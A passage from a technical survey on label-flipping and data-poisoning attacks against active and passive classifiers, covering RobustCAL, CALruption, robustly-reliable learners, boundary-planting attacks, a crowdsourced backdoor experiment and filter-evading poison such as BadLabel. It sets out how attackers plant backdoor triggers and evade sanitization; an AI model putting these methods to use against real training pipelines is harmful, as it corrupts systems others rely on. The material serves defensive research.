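An attacker who reverses every label for 500 rounds has C = 500, as does one who reverses each label with probability 5% over 10,000 rounds. But an attacker who reverses only the labels of pill advertisements, 4% of the mail, has C = 10,000 over the same period, even though only about 400 labels change. So this measure suits attacks that are brief or spread thinly across all messages. When an attacker keeps mislabelling one kind of message, or messages close to the true boundary, C is about as large as n and the guarantees below become empty.

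As a benchmark, Chen and colleagues analyse a passive counting learner that receives all n labels. Let R* be the error of the best candidate on uncorrupted labels. If C is at most n/8 and n is large enough, the learner's error exceeds R* by at most ε plus a constant times R* × C/n. If some candidate is perfect, R* is zero, so the corruption causes no lasting error.

The thresholds 0.3 and 0.5, for example, disagree on 20% of messages. With correct labels, the true threshold has an error rate 20 percentage points lower than the other. Corruption averaging one eighth per round can reverse at most an eighth of the labels on those messages. Each reversed label adds a mistake for the true threshold and removes one for the other, so the lead shrinks by at most 2 × 20/8 = 5 points, to 15. The timing of the corruption doesn't affect this learner, because it compares the candidates over the whole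 stream.

### How RobustCAL discards candidates

Chen and colleagues next examine RobustCAL, a standard active learning algorithm. It extends CAL, a 1994 algorithm by Cohn and colleagues that, as Sharma describes it, queries only points on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. RobustCAL adds an allowance for noisy labels:

1. All candidates start as survivors.
2. When a message arrives, the learner requests its label only if two survivors classify it differently. If they all agree, the label can't help to choose between them.
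3. At checkpoints spaced farther and farther apart, the learner counts the survivors' mistakes on the requested labels and discards every candidate that trails the leader by too much.
4. At the end, it chooses the survivor with the fewest mistakes.

The number of labels depends on how fast the disagreement shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient θ measures. If candidates each differ from the best one on at most a share r of messages, then the messages on which any of them disagree make up at most a share θr of the total. For evenly spread scores, θ is at most 2, since thresholds within r of 0.3 disagree only between 0.3 − r and 0.3 + r. For linear classifiers through the origin on data spread uniformly over a ball, θ can be as large as π√d, where d is the number of inputs.

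In the original algorithm, "too much" means more than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues show that this rule can fail even when the corruption is mild. In a spam version of their counterexample, newsletters make up 64% of the mail, and readers are evenly split on whether they are spam. A scam that is always labelled "spam" makes up another 1%. Filter A blocks the newsletters and the scam, filter B lets both through, and both filters classify all other mail correctly. A is better, with an error of 32% compared with B's 33%.

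Now the attacker lowers the share of newsletters marked "spam" from 50% to 46.9%, a corruption of only 1/32 per round. A's measured error rises to 34% and B's falls to 31%. With enough messages, the gap becomes statistically significant and the learner discards A. If the attacker then stops, a passive learner recovers once the stream is more than four times as long as the attack. RobustCAL can't recover because it has discarded the better filter, so in this example its error stays one percentage point higher.

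The remedy is a looser rule. Let ρ be the share of messages on which a candidate and the leader disagree. After t messages, the learner now discards a candidate only if its measured error exceeds the leader's by more than

√(2βρ/t) + 3β/(2t) + ρ/2,

where β grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The first two terms allow for chance and shrink as t grows, while the third is new and doesn't shrink. Apart from the allowance for chance, the learner drops a candidate only if the labels contradict it on more than three quarters of the messages in dispute, where previously anything over half was enough.

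The method works as long as the corruption stays below one eighth of the messages at every checkpoint. On uncorrupted labels, the best candidate is wrong on at most half of the messages it disputes with any rival. The attacker can raise this share by at most one eighth, to five eighths, which is still below the three-quarters cutoff for elimination. In the newsletter example, A and B disagree on 65% of the mail, so A is eliminated only if it trails B by more than 32.5 points. It trails by only three.

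With the looser rule, RobustCAL matches the accuracy of the passive benchmark. If θ is constant, it requests R*n + log n labels, up to constant and logarithmic factors, which is as few as without an attack.

### Early corruption

The condition has to hold at every checkpoint, including the first ones. Suppose the learner compares 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds, accepts a 5% risk of failure and has checkpoints at powers of two. The true threshold is again 0.3, and the attacker answers every early request with "good".

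At 256 messages, the allowance for chance is still so wide that the learner discards no thresholds. A single flipped label, which was enough to ruin the binary search, would have no effect. At 512, the learner discards every threshold below about 0.48, including the true one. It then requests labels only above 0.48 and receives correct answers, but it can't restore the thresholds it discarded. It settles at about 0.48, an error of 18%.

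If the stream contains a million messages, the attacker was active for only 0.05% of it. About 358 of his answers were false, too few to noticeably affect a passive learner trained on all million labels. RobustCAL therefore tolerates a few wrong answers but fails when the attacker controls the answers for long enough at the start.

### Reducing queries instead of eliminating candidates

To avoid this failure, Chen and colleagues designed CALruption, an algorithm that never discards a candidate. Instead, it lowers the rate at which the learner requests labels that matter only to poor candidates. They took the idea from work by Gupta, Koren and Talwar on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

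The algorithm divides the stream into epochs, each four times as long as the one before:

1. In the first epoch, the learner requests every label. Later, it requests the label of message x with a probability q(x).
2. It gives a requested label the weight 1/q(x), so that one label requested with probability 1% stands for a hundred similar messages. An average of such weighted labels can swing wildly, so the learner uses Catoni's estimator, which dampens extreme values.
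3. After each epoch, it estimates how far each candidate's error lies above the best. These estimates rely mainly on the latest epoch, with a small contribution from earlier ones.
4. It sorts the candidates into nested layers by this gap (at most ½, at most ¼, and so on) and sets q(x) for the next epoch. The probability is high where two good candidates disagree about x and low where the disagreement involves a poor one.

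While a pair of candidates stays in the same layer, its query probability falls by a factor of four each time the epoch length quadruples. The learner therefore uses roughly the same number of labels on that pair in each epoch, and the total number of labels it uses to keep checking poor candidates grows only with the logarithm of n.

In the threshold example, an early attack could make 0.3 look like a poor candidate, but the learner would still sometimes request labels between 0.3 and 0.5. Once the attack ends, those labels come back as "spam", and the estimated gap for 0.3 shrinks. According to Chen and colleagues' bound, the distortion left by past corruption falls to a quarter of its previous size with each further epoch.

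The table compares the results, assuming that θ is a constant and leaving out other constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Condition on the corruption | Error above R* | Labels requested | Messages needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive counting learner | C at most n/8 | ε + R*C/n | n | 1/ε + R*/ε² |
| RobustCAL, looser rule | at most t/8 at every checkpoint t | ε + R*C/n | R*n + log n | 1/ε + R*/ε² |
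| CALruption | none | ε + C/n | (R*)²n + log n + C | 1/ε² |

CALruption thus needs about one extra label for each unit of corruption. It also needs more unlabelled messages than RobustCAL, because it evaluates candidates more cautiously. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this is avoidable.

In its worst case, CALruption's error is also higher than the passive learner's, because CALruption's C/n term isn't multiplied by R*. This larger term applies only to epochs in which corruption exceeds 1/32 of the messages. If the attacker corrupts one short early epoch heavily and stays below that level afterwards, the two bounds are close. If corruption continues at a steady rate, RobustCAL with the looser rule may do better, since it needs a shorter stream and so encounters less corruption.

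The published version of the paper adds that CALruption withstands an attacker who adapts to everything that has happened so far, provided he commits to each round's corruption before seeing the message. Chen and colleagues don't cover an attacker who sees both the message and the learner's request before he answers.

CALruption is not practical. It is computationally inefficient because it estimates the difference in error between every pair of candidates. This is manageable for 1,000 thresholds, but not for linear classifiers with 100 inputs and ten possible values per weight, which give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. The constants are also very large. For 1,000 candidates, a 5% risk of failure and ε = 1%, the theorem requires more than 100 billion unlabelled messages.

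### Predictions with a guaranteed level of robustness

A learner with low overall error can still mislabel a particular message, and an attacker may care about only one message. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma attach a guarantee to each prediction. For every input, the learner gives a label and a level η. The label is certain to be correct if the true classifier is among the candidates and the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training data. Here the budget counts the examples he changes, so mislabelling only pill advertisements counts as 4% corruption, not 100%.

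Suppose a learner has 1,000 labelled messages with evenly spread scores, all the labels fit a threshold of 0.3, and it must classify a new message at 0.5. Any threshold that classifies this message as good contradicts about 200 of the labels, so if the message were good, the attacker must have changed about 200 labels. The learner therefore answers "spam" with a level of just under 20%. Easy examples like this one get stronger guarantees than examples near the threshold. For a message at 0.31, the level is only about 1%, because ten changed labels could account for the data.

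To compute the level for any set of candidates, the learner runs a counting learner twice, forcing it to label the new message first "spam" and then "good". If the two runs allow equally many mistakes, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that allows fewer mistakes, and the level is the share of mistakes under the other label minus 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

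Many earlier certificates, such as those for neural networks, guarantee only that a prediction is stable. A filter that labels every message good meets that guarantee under any attack. A guarantee that the prediction is correct is more useful, but it requires assuming that the true classifier is among the candidates.

An attacker within the budget can't make a guaranteed prediction wrong, but he can make the learner abstain. With a 1% budget in the threshold example, he can cast doubt only on messages within 0.02 of the true threshold, so the other 96% keep their guarantee whatever he does. In general, a prediction keeps its guarantee if all candidates that differ from the true classifier on at most 2η of the data agree on it. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee more. Their proof uses two classifiers that the attacker makes equally plausible.

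The guaranteed region can shrink quickly as the number of input features, d, grows. For linear classifiers through the origin on uniform data, the share of examples without a guarantee is at most π√d(2η + ε), where η is the share of the data that is poisoned. With η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, at least 80% of predictions have a guarantee when there are nine features. This lower bound falls to 34% for 100 features and to zero above about 230. Balcan and colleagues also build on the band method to obtain an efficient algorithm for log-concave data under malicious noise, and the share it leaves without a guarantee also grows with √d·η.

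### Requesting fewer labels for the same guarantee

The active version takes the budget η as an input. It goes through a pool of m messages in order and keeps every candidate that makes at most ηm mistakes on the labels requested so far. As in RobustCAL, it requests a message's label only if two of these candidates disagree about it. If the attacker stays within his budget, the true classifier never makes more than ηm mistakes, so the learner never discards it. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker sees each query before answering and uses his whole budget on the labels that the learner requests.

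For a pool of 1,000 messages and a budget of 1%, the learner tolerates ten mistakes. The flip at 0.5 that misled the binary search counts as only one mistake against the true threshold, so that threshold remains a candidate. If there is no attack, the learner requests about 100 labels, which is ten times as many as binary search but a tenth of the pool. With a budget of 10% it requests about 500, because it must keep many more candidates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows with θηm + θd, where d is now the VC dimension, so active learning saves many labels only when the budget is small.

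If the attacker corrupts the pool in advance and can't predict the learner's random choices, the number of labels needed by another version doesn't depend on the pool's size, but its guarantee covers fewer inputs. In the threshold example with a 1% budget, messages within about 0.05 of the true threshold could lose their guarantee, compared with 0.02 before.

CALruption doesn't need to know the amount of corruption, while Balcan and colleagues' learner may permanently discard the true classifier if the attacker exceeds the stated budget. But that learner's guarantee applies to individual messages and covers attackers who concentrate on one kind of mail.

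The main version also assumes that some candidate is perfect on clean data. If no candidate is, the learner needs an upper limit on the best candidate's error. The learner's guaranteed predictions can then be wrong, but only where every candidate within that limit is also wrong.

### Later work

Several later works relax these assumptions or study related attacks. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) deals with very flexible sets of candidates. If the learner allows any pattern of spam and good mail along the score, some candidate fits all the labels and still classifies the message at 0.5 as good, so the original method must abstain. Blum and Saless make the guarantee depend on the complexity of the true classifier. A single threshold switches class once, but a classifier that also classifies a sliver around 0.5 as good switches three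 times. The learner can therefore guarantee that the message is spam if the true classifier has fewer than three switches. For some sets of candidates, their method also avoids retraining for every new message.

When the attacker targets one message, learning is much harder without a perfect candidate. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best achievable excess error is then of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. With a perfect candidate, it is of order dη. For a threshold (d = 1) and 1% corruption (η = 0.01), with all constants set to 1, the excess error is 10% without a perfect candidate and 1% with one.

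The learner must also randomise to achieve that rate, because an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. The rate holds even if the attacker sees the random numbers before he corrupts the data. Both works concern passive learning.

Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies a different attacker, who can insert chosen examples into a stream but can't falsify their labels. The learner predicts each label before seeing it, and may abstain without penalty on inserted examples. Heinzler extends earlier results of this kind to learning thresholds when some labels are randomly flipped, so that one label is no longer enough to rule out a candidate threshold.

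In *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker hides corrupted members inside a network, and the learner uses label queries to find them. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds most of them, and the number of queries it uses depends on the attacker's power and on how well connected the original network was.

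## Attack experiments on learners that choose their examples

Most active learners in practice use uncertainty sampling, which is simpler than the algorithms in these proofs. The learner trains a model on a few labelled examples, requests the label of the example the model is least sure about, and retrains. If the model gives each message a probability p of being spam, the learner picks the message with the smallest |2p − 1|. A message with p = 0.52 scores 0.04 and one with p = 0.97 scores 0.94, so the learner requests the label of the first. For a linear classifier, the chosen message is the one nearest the current boundary.

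With more than two classes, a learner can measure uncertainty in several ways. Least confidence uses the highest class probability, margin sampling uses the gap between the two highest, and entropy uses how evenly the probability is spread over all classes. Suppose a model splits the probability for one image 50–50 between two classes and gives another image probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Margin sampling selects the first image, while the other two rules select the second.

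An attacker who knows the learner's selection rule and can submit examples can design ones that the learner will select for labeling. If the learner picks 100 messages at random from 10,000, a planted message has a 1% chance of being selected, but under uncertainty sampling, a planted message exactly on the current boundary is almost certain to be selected.

### Planting examples on the boundary

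*Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated such an attack on a support vector machine with two-dimensional data. In each round, the attacker added the example near the current boundary that would lower accuracy most once labeled.

David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised the assumptions behind the 2014 attack. (Brad Miller, first author of the 2014 paper, is a different person.) The 2014 attacker knew the true distribution of examples and labels, and the exact classifier after every round. An attacker who had to learn the classifier from outside might need to probe it intensively between label requests, and the number of probes grows with the number of inputs.

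The main objection in the 2017 critique was that the attack in the 2014 experiment depended on planted examples receiving wrong labels, which could happen because the labeller followed neither the best possible boundary nor the true class probabilities. David Miller's group considered frequent mislabelling unrealistic, and tested whether planted examples do harm when the labeller is consistent.

The attacker knew the learner's data and current boundary, but not the true distribution. In each round, the attacker moved copies of all the training examples straight onto the boundary and planted the copy with the lowest expected utility. To compute a copy's expected utility, the attacker retrained the classifier with the copy under each possible label and measured how well the retrained classifier agreed with the known labels and with the current predictions on the remaining examples.

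The defence was a mixed strategy. With probability p, the learner requested the label of the example with the highest expected utility, and otherwise it used uncertainty sampling. A variant replaced the expected-utility queries with random ones.

On two overlapping Gaussian clusters, where the learner started with ten labelled examples, the attack tilted the boundary and raised the error of pure uncertainty sampling for about the first 15 queries. After that the learner recovered. Once its boundary was nearly right, correctly labelled examples on that boundary could even help refine it. Miller and colleagues expected wrong labels would have made the damage last.

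The attack delayed learning much more on images of the handwritten digits 5 and 6, which have 784 inputs. The results are error curves averaged over ten trials, so the table compares the strategies by rank and by the shape of their curves instead of by accuracy.

| Selection strategy (digits) | Without the attack | With the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty sampling only | Best | Worst |
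| Highest expected utility only | Fastest at first, then settles on a poorer boundary | The same pattern |
| Mixed, p from 0.25 to 0.75 | Little difference between values of p | Better as p rises, with a fast and steady fall in error at 0.75 |
| Random only | Poor | Good |

In the digit experiment, some planted images showed a 5 and a 6 on top of each other. The labeller was a support vector machine trained on the full data set, and it always gave an answer. A person might have refused to label such an image, which would have weakened the attack.

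### Correct labels can serve the attacker

In June 2020, security researchers tested whether people would supply the labels that this kind of attack needs. They set up their own image classifier on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that picks out images a model is unsure about and sends them to workers on Mechanical Turk. Of the 1,000 photographs they submitted, 210 carried a faint pattern. They wanted to install a backdoor that would make the classifier assign any image with the pattern to a chosen class.

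All the marked images passed the service's selection test. The workers gave 98.1% of them the label the attacker wanted and labelled the rest "unsure". They labelled 99.1% of the unmarked images correctly.

The attacker wanted the correct label, so workers who gave it were not deceived about what they saw. A photograph of a Rottweiler with a faint pattern added still shows a Rottweiler. The 98.1% therefore measures how reliable honest labellers are, and asking more workers or removing careless ones would not have stopped the attack. However, the workers could choose only from five classes and "unsure", and nobody had told them to look for tampering.

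The researchers measured the effect on the classifier in separate simulations. On ImageNet, the retrained classifier assigned more than 90% of marked test images to the attacker's class, although planted images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. That share averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured how much the selection rule contributes to such an attack. Their learner labelled 10% of a pool of images over ten rounds, and their attacker planted correctly labelled, marked images amounting to 0.5% of the pool. He could also adjust those images to raise their entropy on the current model. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

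| Selection rule | Planted images selected, unadjusted | Planted images selected, adjusted | Marked test images assigned to the attacker's class, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

When the researchers forced the learner to select every planted image in the first round, the attack succeeded on 46.0% of marked test images. It succeeded about as often under two of the three uncertainty rules, where the learner chose the images itself. Margin sampling resisted the attack better, but the attacker had tuned his images for entropy. The result shows the benefit of using a rule that the attacker didn't prepare for. It doesn't establish that margin sampling is safer against an attacker who prepares for it.

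Knowledge of the model mattered just as much. When Zhi and colleagues adjusted the images using a different model from the learner's, the learner selected them no more often than random sampling would. Different images had high entropy under different models, even when the models were similarly accurate. The SageMaker researchers' attack didn't need the model's internal settings, but in their simulations the attacker could request up to about 520,000 predictions from the model. Limiting how many predictions outsiders can request would probably make both attacks harder.

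### One malicious labeller among eleven

A malicious labeller can attack by supplying wrong labels, without planting examples. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, simulated eleven labellers for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with 3,000 training and 2,000 test images of airplanes and frogs. The honest labellers were wrong 5% of the time, and one malicious labeller marked airplanes as frogs.

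Their method combines several defences:

1. The learner sorts the images into clusters of similar ones and, in each cluster, requests labels for the images least like those already labelled. This is a form of diversity sampling.
2. It adds altered copies of labelled images to the training set, which costs no extra labels.
3. After retraining, it tests the model on a small set of trusted labels that the attacker can't see.
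4. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, three other people relabel the new images. The learner discards images on which they disagree, and lowers its confidence in a labeller whose answer the three contradict.

The comparison was with a learner that picked images at random and had none of these defences.

| Condition | Random selection | Lin and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
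| Honest errors only | 89% accuracy after 1,186 labels on average | 89% after 572 labels |
| With the malicious labeller | 44–52% accuracy, even with all 3,000 labels | 89% with about a third of the labels |

The random learner's collapse to near 50% accuracy is surprising. If the eleven labellers shared the work equally, the malicious one would mislabel about 9% of the airplanes, and honest errors would bring the total to about 14%. In the CIFAR-10 relabelling study, human errors in 9% of labels lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. A model would get near 50% by calling every image a frog, which one would expect only if most airplane labels were wrong. The malicious labeller may have had more influence in the simulation than "one in eleven" suggests.

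The experiment also can't show how much the choice of images helped, because the trusted set and the relabelling could account for most of the benefit. Relabelling would make the learner discard roughly one in six of the images it rechecks, including many whose original label was right. Lin and colleagues cite a human accuracy of 93.91% on CIFAR-10, and at that accuracy three labellers all give the correct answer only 83% of the time.

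The researchers did not test uncertainty sampling, although they argue that it is more exposed to planted examples, which tend to lie near the decision boundary. In a separate test with planted examples, their method needed half as many labels as random selection to reach similar accuracy.

### Flips near and far from the boundary

None of these experiments compares flipping labels far from the boundary with flipping labels near it. But we can calculate what an uncertainty sampler should encounter if the data are Gaussian and the pool is so large that every query falls exactly on the learner's current boundary. Suppose the attacker has flipped either the 10% of labels farthest from the true boundary or the 10% nearest to it. If the learner's boundary is off by an angle α, the distance from a queried example to the true boundary is sin α times the absolute value of a standard normal variable,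 regardless of the number of input features.

| Angle between the boundaries | Learner's current error | Wrong answers, farthest 10% flipped | Wrong answers, nearest 10% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60° | 33% | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| 30° | 17% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10° | 5.6% | almost none | 53% |
| 5° | 2.8% | almost none | 85% |

As with the band method, far flips matter only at the start, and near flips take over as the learner improves.

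No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction by attacking an active learner with equal numbers of far, near and random flips. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, comes closest. It compares uncertainty sampling with random sampling on three tabular data sets (breast tumours, banknotes and signals from the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope), using logistic regression and 100 repetitions. The learner started with 20 trusted labels and requested more in batches of five until it had 120.

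Uy either spread wrong labels evenly or made them more likely near a reference boundary, taken from a separate random forest trained on the correct labels. Up to 30% of labels were wrong on average, but no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label. This is Massart noise without an attacker, so the errors could not dominate any region as they do in the last rows of the table above.

With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three data sets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) across the learning curve. On the tumour data, errors near the boundary reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did, at average error rates from 2.5% to 20%. Uy found no such difference on the other two data sets. Even with 30% of labels wrong, uncertainty sampling did no worse than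 random sampling on average over the curve.

Errors near the boundary could hurt an uncertainty sampler because it receives more of them or because each one does more harm. To separate these explanations, Uy raised the rate of evenly spread errors until the learner received about as many wrong labels as it did with errors near the reference boundary. The errors near the boundary then did no detectable extra harm, and on the telescope data they did slightly less harm at two of the eight error rates.

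The matched test doesn't show whether far or near flips are worse, because almost all the errors in both sets it compares are close to the learner's boundary. An uncertainty sampler requests labels near its own boundary, so most of the errors it receives are there even when errors are evenly spread.

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) compares more selection rules but doesn't control where the errors fall. It reports that entropy sampling collects more wrong labels than random sampling because it picks examples that are hard to label. Diversity sampling did well on several data sets when noise was light, but got much worse when noise was heavy. The same happened to BADGE, a method that combines uncertainty with diversity.

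A likely reason is that each example chosen for diversity represents a whole neighbourhood. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, point out that even if the example's label is wrong, the learner treats the neighbourhood as covered and selects examples elsewhere. They look for suspicious labels during selection and query those neighbourhoods again. Mots'oehli and Baek (2024), in *GCI-ViTAL*, compared random, entropy, margin and hybrid selection with up to 60% wrong labels, but the flips did not depend on the image.

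*Active Poisoning* (2024), which attacks classifiers of brain signals, is the one recent study to target examples far from the decision boundary. The attacker, instead of the learner, uses the uncertainty score to pick the examples the model is most confident about, then adds a trigger and changes their labels. The paper gives the usual reason for flipping far examples, that they should distort the boundary most, but a learner that uses uncertainty sampling would rarely request those labels.

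### What mixed selection costs and leaves open

A learner that makes some of its queries at random is harder to predict. In the worst case, it learns nothing from the random queries. If three quarters of its queries are random, it needs four times as many labels to make the same number of uncertainty queries.

The experiments suggest that random selection reduces performance much less. Without an attack, Miller and colleagues found little difference between mixtures with p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, although purely random selection did poorly on the digits. *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) cites earlier findings that random selection does as well as most complex rules when everything else is equal. Uncertainty sampling can even be worse than random sampling. On Uy's telescope data with correct labels, it improved balanced accuracy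 by 1.1 points, but its detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate was 9.2 percentage points lower.

Expected-utility queries take a lot of computing time. With 190 unlabelled examples and two possible labels for each, the learner must retrain the classifier 380 times to choose one query.

Mixing also changes which label flips reach the learner, so it protects more against near flips but less against far ones. In the Gaussian example with an angle of 5 degrees, making three quarters of the queries random cuts the share of wrong answers from 85% to 29% if the attacker flipped the nearest labels, but raises it from almost zero to 7.5% if the attacker flipped the farthest ones. Unlike CALruption, the mixed strategy doesn't weight the answers by how unlikely each query was.

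Random selection can't exclude planted examples either, because it picks them in proportion to their share of the pool. An attacker who can submit enough examples doesn't need to know the selection rule. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, planted images made up 0.5% of the pool, and the learner that selected at random assigned 16.4% of marked test images to the attacker's class. They suggest randomising or combining selection rules as a defence but did not test this.

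The 2017 test of the mixed strategy also favoured the defence, because the attacker planted the examples with the lowest expected utility, which an expected-utility query ranks last. An attacker who knew about the mixture could plant examples that score reasonably well under both rules, and it is unknown how much the mixture would then protect the learner.

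## Experiments with checking and correcting labels

An operator with money for more labels can also spend it on checking existing ones. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes that a label flip creates no strange-looking artefacts. An inspector can therefore notice it only by comparing the label with something else, such as the labels of similar messages, a model's prediction or a trusted person's answer.

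### What hiding costs the attacker

A pill advertisement marked "good" stands out in all of these comparisons. Its near-copies are still labeled "spam", and a model might give it a 98% probability of being spam, so the label "good" has a logistic loss of 3.9. If the model gives a borderline newsletter a 60% probability of being spam, the label "good" has a loss of only 0.9. Honest readers may well call that newsletter good 40% of the time, so one such label is no evidence of an attack.

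An attacker who fears inspection therefore has to avoid flipping labels far from the true boundary. We can calculate how much this weakens the attack on the averaging learner with Gaussian data. Suppose the operator catches every flip beyond a certain distance from the boundary and none closer. The attacker still flips 10% of the labels, choosing by displacement along the boundary as before, but only within that distance.

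| Where the attacker can flip labels | Share of examples there | Tilt | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere | 100% | 28.8° | 16.0% |
| Within 1 of the true boundary | 68% | 23.9° | 13.3% |
| Within 0.5 | 38% | 18.4° | 10.2% |
| Within 0.25 | 20% | 11.5° | 6.4% |

Catching every flip on the farthest third of the data reduces the damage this attacker does by less than three percentage points. The operator can cut the damage by more than half only by recognising flips at distances where honest mistakes are also common.

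### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu correct labels automatically. For each training example, their method

1. finds the k most similar examples, not counting the example itself,
2. works out what share of them carry the most common label,
3. gives the example that label if the share is at least a threshold η, and otherwise leaves it alone.

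The operator can repeat this until no label changes.

The experiments used a linear classifier with the hinge loss and 100 training examples from each of three data sets (breast tumours, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam). The attacker flipped labels one at a time, retraining the classifier each time to find the most damaging flip. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the error rose to 2.8 times its original level on the tumours, 6.0 times on the digits and 4.5 times on the spam. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its level on clean data for the tumours and the spam, and rose very slightly for the digits. On clean labels, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

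However, the experiment gave the defender a lot of help. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 trusted examples, as many as the classifier had for training. They also set the threshold η to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always reaches that share, so the method replaced every label with its neighbours' majority label, regardless of the original. Higher thresholds made the defence less effective.

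This method fails when the flipped labels are close together. Suppose it compares each of the 30 near-copies of a pill advertisement with the other 29. If the attacker has flipped one label, the other 29 copies are still marked "spam" and the method corrects it. If he has flipped 16, each correctly labelled copy has 16 neighbours marked "good" and 13 marked "spam". The method then changes the 14 remaining correct labels to "good", so all 30 copies are mislabelled. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated flips to future work.

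### Poison built to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how far coordination can go. Their attacker adds new examples and doesn't flip existing labels. The defender discards the most suspicious 5% of each class before training a linear classifier. They tried five filters, which measured

- distance from the average of the class,
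- the same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages,
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour,
- loss on a model trained on all the data,
- how poorly the example fits the main directions in which the data vary.

The attacker evades the last three filters by placing the poisoned examples in tight groups. Each example then has close neighbours, and the model tends to fit the whole group, which lowers the group's loss. Because a few poisoned examples hardly move the class averages, the attacker can evade the first two filters by searching for the most damaging positions within the permitted distance. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

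Grouping the poisoned points doesn't weaken this attack. Koh and colleagues prove that for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can have the same effect as any larger set of the same total weight, if the filter is fixed and the permitted region for each class is convex. The attacker in their experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, information that few spammers have.

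*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that such filters are weak because they assume poison lies far from clean data. An attacker who only flips labels can't choose where the examples lie, but real mail already contains tight groups because the messages in a spam campaign are nearly identical.

### Keeping the examples with small losses

Most methods for neural networks treat a high loss as a sign that an example's label may be wrong. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, trace the idea to self-paced learning in 2010, which gave more weight to examples with small losses. In Co-teaching (2018), two networks train side by side, and each picks the small-loss examples that the other learns from. DivideMix ignores the labels of high-loss examples but still learns from the images.

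These methods depend on the tendency of networks to learn common patterns before they memorise isolated wrong labels, which means the wrong labels still have high losses early in training.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BadLabel*, designed label flips that reverse this order, so that a network fits the wrong labels before the correct ones. They trained a network on clean labels for 120 passes through the data and recorded throughout how badly each possible wrong label fit each image. They then flipped the labels of the images with the worst-fitting wrong labels. These images lie far from the class boundaries and close to one another. When a new network is trained on the corrupted data, the wrong labels tend to have lower loss than the correct ones after five passes.

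The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, averaged over the last ten training passes. Robust DivideMix is Zhang and colleagues' repaired version of DivideMix.

| Training method | Random flips | Errors near the class boundaries | BadLabel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 64.8% | 74.1% | 55.7% |
| Co-teaching | 84.7% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| DivideMix | 94.7% | 82.9% | 57.7% |
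| Robust DivideMix | 94.7% | 89.2% | 86.0% |

DivideMix almost cancels the effect of random flips, but against BadLabel it gains only two points over standard training. The first row is one of the few comparisons of far, near and random flips on a neural network, and the far flips do the most damage. A noise model produced the near errors without an attacker coordinating them, so the comparison doesn't cover the strongest near attack. Most attackers also couldn't flip anywhere near 40% of the labels. With 20% flipped, standard training reached 75.3% accuracy against BadLabel and 82.6% against random flips.

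Robust DivideMix nudges every label in the direction that raises its loss. After a few passes of training, the nudge affects the losses of wrong labels more than those of correct ones, so the wrong labels end up with higher losses and the method can separate the two again. It reached 73.3% accuracy when BadLabel had flipped 60% of the labels, while DivideMix fell to 16.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' own figures, ProMix was more accurate at the 20% rate (94.6% against 91.8%), although they write that Robust DivideMix was the most accurate method at every rate. They designed Robust DivideMix for BadLabel and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

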